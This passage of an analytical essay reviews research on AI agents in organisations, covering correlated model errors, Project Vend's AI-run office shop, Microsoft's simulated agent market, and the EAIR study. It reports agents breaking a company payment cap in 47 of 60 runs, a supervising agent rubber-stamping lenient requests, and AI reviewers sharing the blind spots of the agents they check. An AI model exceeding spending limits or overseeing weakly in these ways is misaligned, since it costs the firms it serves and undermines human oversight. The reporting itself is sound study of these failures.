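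Using different models reduces shared errors less than a buyer might hope. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, against 33 per cent by chance. In a second collection, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent. Models from the same company made more similar mistakes, and so did more accurate models, even when different companies had built them.

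A firm might have one model check another and send a case to a person whenever the two disagree. If the models' errors were independent, they would disagree on about 67 of every 100 cases that both get wrong. At the measured rate, they disagree on 40, so the other 60 never reach a person.

Part of this similarity may come from the questions. A test this large contains some misleading questions and some with the wrong answer marked as correct. As models improve, these questions account for more of their remaining "errors", and good models should answer them alike. Kim and colleagues found a similar pattern when 20 models rated how well CVs fitted job advertisements. That task has no marked answers, though the researchers measured error against their own ratings.

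They then simulated 20 firms that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same kind of job. If every firm ranked applicants at random, about 0.3 per cent of applicants would get no interview. If every firm used the same model, 75 per cent would get none. If each firm picked a model at random, about 20 per cent would get none. Buying from different suppliers therefore removed most of the exclusion a single model would cause, but far from all of it. Some of the remaining exclusion was probably correct, since 20 perfect recruiters would also agree on who is unqualified.

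The same problem weakens some of the evidence on agent teams. Dochkina used AI models to score the agents' work, as did Agachan and colleagues, and an AI judge tends to overrate answers that contain mistakes it would make itself. Agachan and colleagues used a panel of five judges, but this reduces the bias only to the extent that the judges differ from one another.

### Running a shop

The tests described so far gave agents nearly all the information they needed in files. Running a shop is harder because much of the relevant information is in the physical shop. In the spring of 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, put a version of Claude in charge of a small self-service shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. In this trial, Project Vend, the agent chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers by chat, while people filled the shelves.

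The shop lost money. The agent sold metal cubes for less than it had paid for them and offered staff a 25 per cent discount, although nearly all its customers were staff. It charged $3 for a can of Coke Zero when an office fridge beside the shop had the same drink for free. A shopkeeper would have seen the fridge, but the agent kept its price even after a customer told it about the free drinks, so the problem was partly poor judgment about which facts matter.

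Anthropic reported a second phase in December 2025, with newer models, better records of customers and stock, and shops in more cities. Weeks with a loss had mostly disappeared. The company attributed much of the improvement to procedures that made the agent check costs and delivery times before it quoted a price. It had also added a "chief executive" agent to supervise the shopkeeper, but this helped less, because the supervisor approved about eight times as many requests for lenient treatment of customers as it refused. A supervisor from the same family of models may share the shopkeeper's tendency to please customers. The procedures that helped more were written rules, the kind of techne that Scott thought managers overrate.

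Microsoft's Magentic Marketplace, also from late 2025, simulated a market in which 100 agents bought meals and home repairs from 300 agents that represented businesses. When the buyers received a list of the most suitable businesses, the best models chose almost as well as possible. When they had to search for themselves, they did worse and tended to accept the first offer they received. Replying quickly gave a business 10 to 30 times as large an advantage as offering better quality did. Hayek's argument for markets assumes that buyers compare offers. If many people used such agents, sellers would have good reason to spend money on speed rather than quality. Microsoft tested models from 2025, and newer ones may compare more carefully.

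Agents inside one firm can fail in a similar way. *EAIR* (2026) describes simulated companies in which several agents could approve payments to customers, each up to its own limit, while the company capped the total. The agents broke the cap in 47 of 60 runs. The total was in the records, but nobody was assigned to check it. For example, if five agents may each pay out up to $300 under a $1,000 cap, and each pays $250, they all stay within their own limits but the company spends $1,250. When the researchers put more pressure on the agents to perform, the agents paid out more and checked the payment history less often.

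### Legible people and illegible decisions

Scott assumed that an outsider who wants to compare many people must reduce them to a few standard facts. Kommers, Antoniak and colleagues (2025), in *Meaning Is Not A Metric*, think that language models remove this limit. They draw on the anthropologist Clifford Geertz's idea of "thick description", an account that explains what an action means to the people involved. Their example is the Kula ring, in which Pacific islanders crossed dangerous seas to trade necklaces and armbands that nobody wore. A table of the trades would make no sense without an account of the status the objects carried.

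Until recently only people could write and interpret such accounts, so institutions that dealt with millions of people used numbers. A hospital that wants its patients to live well measures how long they stay and how many are readmitted. A language model could instead read what every patient hopes to be able to do after treatment. The hospital would then have context at a scale that was previously possible only with metrics.

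This is a real change, but the hospital still has to act on what it reads. If it has 40 places for rehabilitation and 60 patients who need one, somebody must rank them, and a ranking turns the accounts back into something like a score. The model's reading is also a simplification, and because it simplifies every patient's account in the same way, a blind spot would affect them all. Kommers and colleagues recognise some of the difficulty. Their list of unsolved problems includes preserving several interpretations and separating what an experience means from how much it matters.

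Better reading also gives more power to whoever does it. French peasants could brick up their windows because they knew what the tax collector counted. People whose messages and complaints a model reads in full can hide less and have no obvious rule to contest, which extends Farrell and Fourcade's worry about hidden categories.

Tallam (2026) makes the opposing argument about the institution's own decisions in *The Khipu Problem*, named after the knotted cords on which Inca officials kept records. Many cords survive, but the people who could read them are gone. Tallam expects something similar when a decision passes through several models, databases, approval rules and members of staff. The organisation may keep every log and still be unable to tell who had the authority to decide, what evidence the system could see, or whether a person who clicked "approve" changed anything.

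Tallam wants systems to record, when they act, whether they had access to relevant information and ignored it or were never allowed to open it. If an insurer's system refuses a claim, a reviewer months later may find the letter, the prompts and the approval but still not know whether the system had access to the medical report. Ignoring the report would be an error of judgment, while being denied access to it would be a fault in the rules. The Robodebt commission faced a similar problem, though no AI was involved, when it had to reconstruct who had decided what from emails and briefing papers.

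The two arguments are compatible. An insurer, for example, could understand its customers better than ever while understanding its own refusals less. Agents may leave better records than officials do, since Microsoft's system logged each time an agent claimed a job, sent a message or changed the code. But no person can read the messages of 1,024 agents, so a reviewer would need a language model to summarise them, and that model may miss the same problems as the agents it is reviewing. Neither work reports an experiment, but a simple one would give reviewers the complete logs of some past decisions, a few of them wrong, and count how many of the faults they could find and explain.

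### From test tasks to organisations

Benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks, have known answers. This favours central control because a coordinating agent can catch errors by checking a sum or running a test. In an organisation, the manager often cannot tell whether a report is right until much later, if ever. This was true of the manager in the laptop experiment, whose interventions did slight harm. The benefits of central checking in Kim, Gu and colleagues' financial tasks should therefore carry over more readily to invoices and code than to hiring or strategy.

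The tests also leave out people with their own interests. Unlike Taylor's machinists, agents in a benchmark do not hold back effort for fear that the target will rise. The researchers set the goal, so nobody disputes what counts as success. Both omissions make coordination look easier than it would be in a firm.

The other difference is time. Most of the experiments lasted minutes or hours, and Cursor's longest run lasted about three weeks, whereas the German foresters' first crop did well for up to eighty years. An agent team that writes a million lines of code in a week has not yet had to maintain them for a decade, after its model has been replaced and its customers' needs have changed.

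Some of the tests' limits put the agents at a disadvantage. Researchers usually give them no memory of earlier tasks and no chance to get to know a customer or a machine. Project Vend's second phase, in which the agent kept records of its customers, suggests that some of this is easy to fix. Project Vend was the only one of these trials with real customers and real money, and it sold snacks to employees of the company that had built the agent.
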